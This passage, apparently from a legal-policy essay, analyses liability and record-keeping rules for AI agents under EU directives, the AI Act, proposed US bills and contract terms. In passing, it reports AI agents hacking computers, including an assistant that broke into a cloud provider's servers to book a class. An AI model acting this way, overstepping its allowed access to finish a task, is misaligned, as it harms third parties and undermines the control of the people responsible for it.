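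The result also depends on how many companies there are. If one firm had supplied both the model and the payment tool, its share would be $30,000, compared with a combined $20,000 for two separate firms. A court that applied the formula mechanically would therefore reward companies for splitting a safeguard between them. The formula is most useful for identifying which missing facts are worth looking for, rather than for calculating what each party owes.

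### Four rules for a missing fact

If nobody can find the preview, the main options are to order companies to disclose what they have, to presume the missing fact against whoever could have recorded it, to make one party pay first, or to follow the contract. These options have very different effects on what companies will record next time.

| Rule | Reason to keep records | Reason to conceal | Effect on users |
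|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure order | Weak, because the order covers only what exists | A company with few records has little to hand over | They may get evidence, but have to sue for it |
| Presumption against the party able to keep the record | Strong | Weak, if a missing record costs as much as a bad one | They win more often, unless keeping the record was their job |
| Default payer | Strong for the payer | Others may withhold evidence from the payer | They get paid sooner, but may take less care |
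| Contract terms | Depends on the terms | Strong if records could defeat a disclaimer | They often bear the loss |

The presumption creates the best incentives for keeping records. Suppose the payment firm knows that its preview left out the name. If the other parties have to prove this, the firm saves $10,000 by deleting the preview. If a court will presume that the name was missing unless the firm produces the preview, the firm saves nothing by deleting it. Under the same presumption, if the preview did include the name, the firm saves $10,000 by keeping a copy.

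Deciding which party to presume against is difficult because the developer's servers also received the preview. A presumption against the developer would be that the name was there, and a court can't presume both that it was there and that it wasn't. The rule therefore has to establish in advance which party must keep each message. It should also let a party rebut the presumption with other evidence, since an honest company can lose a file in a fire.

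American courts use a narrower version. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party must take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records once it expects a lawsuit. A court may presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive the other side of them. These rules deter a vendor from deleting its log on Friday, after it hears about the theft, but give it no reason to save the preview on Wednesday, before it expects a lawsuit.

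### The EU's rules on evidence

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive combines disclosure with presumptions. It applies to AI systems and other products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive.

The laptop company couldn't use the directive, because only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. The directive also excludes property used only for professional purposes and any data used for professional purposes. A better example is an AI agent that manages the heating in someone's home and turns it off while the owner is away in January, causing the pipes to freeze and burst.

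If the owner has enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The manufacturer may have to compile the evidence into a form she can understand instead of handing over a million lines of log entries.

The court must presume that the agent was defective if any of these is true:

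- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The owner shows that the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- She shows that an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage.

If the agent was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused it. Finally, if technical complexity makes the claimant's case excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and the court must then presume it. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

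The manufacturer has to disclose only evidence at its disposal. If it never logged the agent's decisions, it has nothing to disclose and hasn't disobeyed the order. The directive's recitals partly address this gap by treating a product that lacks a logging function as having broken a safety rule, but only where another law requires that function.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed similar rules for fault-based claims involving AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The laptop company's claim would be based on fault, so the company would depend on the disclosure rules of whichever national court heard its case.

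### The AI Act's logs and instructions

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. A system's provider and any organisation that deploys it must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The provider must also supply instructions that explain the system's purpose, capabilities, limits and human oversight, and how deployers can collect and interpret the logs. Deployers must follow these instructions.

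The instructions help with assigning responsibility as well as with safety. If they require a person to review every rejected job applicant and a customer skips the review, the provider can point to the breach. That gives providers an incentive to write demanding instructions that few customers will follow. A court should therefore ask whether the customer could realistically have done what the instructions required.

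These duties don't yet apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. For almost a year, then, claimants will be able to use the new directive's disclosure rules against companies that the AI Act doesn't yet require to keep logs.

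Six months is also short compared with the time people have to sue. Under the directive, a claimant generally has three years from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. A company could meet the AI Act's minimum, delete its logs after seven months, and receive a claim a year later. An AI agent that buys laptops is not on the Act's high-risk list, so even this minimum wouldn't apply to its vendor.

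### Making one party pay first

For the midnight case, IMDA's group considered having the law make the vendor pay first. The vendor would then be the one that needed the preview, to recover the right amounts from the developer and the payment firm. A vendor that expected this would probably save every preview and insist on access to the payment firm's logs.

This works only if the vendor can get its money back. A small vendor may have no power to negotiate with a large model developer, and the developer's terms may rule out any claim. The vendor would then bear the whole loss or go bankrupt, and the developer would have little reason to improve its records or its model. The EU directive reduces the risk to injured people if the vendor goes bankrupt, because they can claim the full amount from any company liable for the damage.

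Insurance could also give vendors a reason to keep adequate logs before any accident, because an insurer might refuse to cover an agent without them. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that speakers at a Congressional Internet Caucus event in October discussed an insurance scheme for catastrophic AI risks based on the Price-Anderson Act. Under that law, American nuclear operators buy private insurance and share any accident costs above their coverage. The incentive to keep logs would disappear if every vendor paid the same premium regardless of its records.

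### The US AI Agent Accountability Act

On October 1, 2026, US senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make companies liable when their agents hack into computers. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that the bill would apply parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to an operator that knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they failed to implement reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. The federal and state attorneys general could sue to block offences.

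The bill wouldn't help recover the deposit, because the purchasing agent paid with a tool it was allowed to use and didn't hack anything. The bill could apply to the assistant that broke into a cloud provider's servers to book Alice's class. Someone suing the assistant's developer would need to know what the developer's tests had shown and which safeguards it had added, but wouldn't have to prove that any human wanted the break-in.

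Under a "had reason to know" standard, as in negligence law, a developer gains little by not testing whether its agents hack, particularly after this summer's incidents. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer interviewed by Johnson, argues that even under existing law, only the first company whose agents hacked could plausibly claim ignorance. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, is more sceptical and wouldn't use the current CFAA for these attacks.

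Having to prove "reasonable safeguards" would give developers a reason to document their tests and precautions, but criminal penalties could make them more cautious about publishing what went wrong. Ohm's remark about a confession was based on OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack. According to Dickinson Wright, OpenAI also cites that report in its defence against a lawsuit by the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology. To keep companies candid, lawmakers could reduce penalties for those that report incidents promptly, while still letting victims use the reports to claim compensation.

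The bill could also shift some risk to users. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Hawley wants criminal liability for users who knowingly deploy an agent and allow it to commit crimes. That seems fair for someone who ignores repeated warnings, but less fair for a customer who was told only in general terms that agents may behave unexpectedly.

The bill had not become law when Dickinson Wright reviewed it on November 9. A new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*), and any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan interest in several areas of AI policy but expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any laws uncertain.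 President Trump has repeatedly rejected calls for more AI regulation.

Senator Mark Warner introduced the similarly named AI AGENT Act, a separate proposal, as S. 5051 in July, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). According to FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*, the draft would require platforms with more than 50 million monthly US users to let consumers authorise agents to act for them, and to maintain interfaces for this purpose. Such an interface could make reconstruction easier, because a platform could log an agent's actions separately from its user's.

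### Disclaimers and better contract terms

Congress is considering making developers pay, but some contracts shift responsibility to the customer. Dickinson Wright reports that a major AI provider's updated commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" if the AI makes a mistake. If the laptop company had accepted such terms from every supplier of its agent, and a court enforced them, the company would bear the whole $60,000 whether or not the preview included the name.

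A disclaimer like this saves the cost of arguing about the facts, but it also removes much of the provider's financial reason to record them. If the terms make an exception for the provider's own serious carelessness, as the law in some places requires, the provider has even less reason to keep a detailed log, because the log could be the only evidence that defeats the disclaimer. The customer ends up paying for faults it can't fix, since it can't retrain the model or change the payment tool.

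Disclaimers generally bind only the parties that agreed to them, so a stranger whose computer an agent attacks can still sue the provider. Under the EU directive, a contract can't exclude or limit a company's liability to an injured person. In the United States, the Senate Judiciary Committee's proposed *AI LEAD Act* has a title on "unconscionable liability limitations" and sections on the liability of developers and deployers.

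None of these laws and proposals would give the laptop company the missing preview. Its best chance was to ask for better terms before it bought the agent. The vendor could have promised to save the full text of every message between the agent and the payment tool for three years, and to hand over the relevant ones within five days of a reported loss. The two sides could also have agreed to assume that any missing message contained whatever was worst for the vendor. To accept these terms safely, the vendor would have needed the same terms from the payment firm.

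The company would also have needed to check the liability cap in the vendor's contract. The $25,000 cap would cover the $20,000 that the other parties owe if the preview left out the name, but not the $30,000 they owe if the preview included it.
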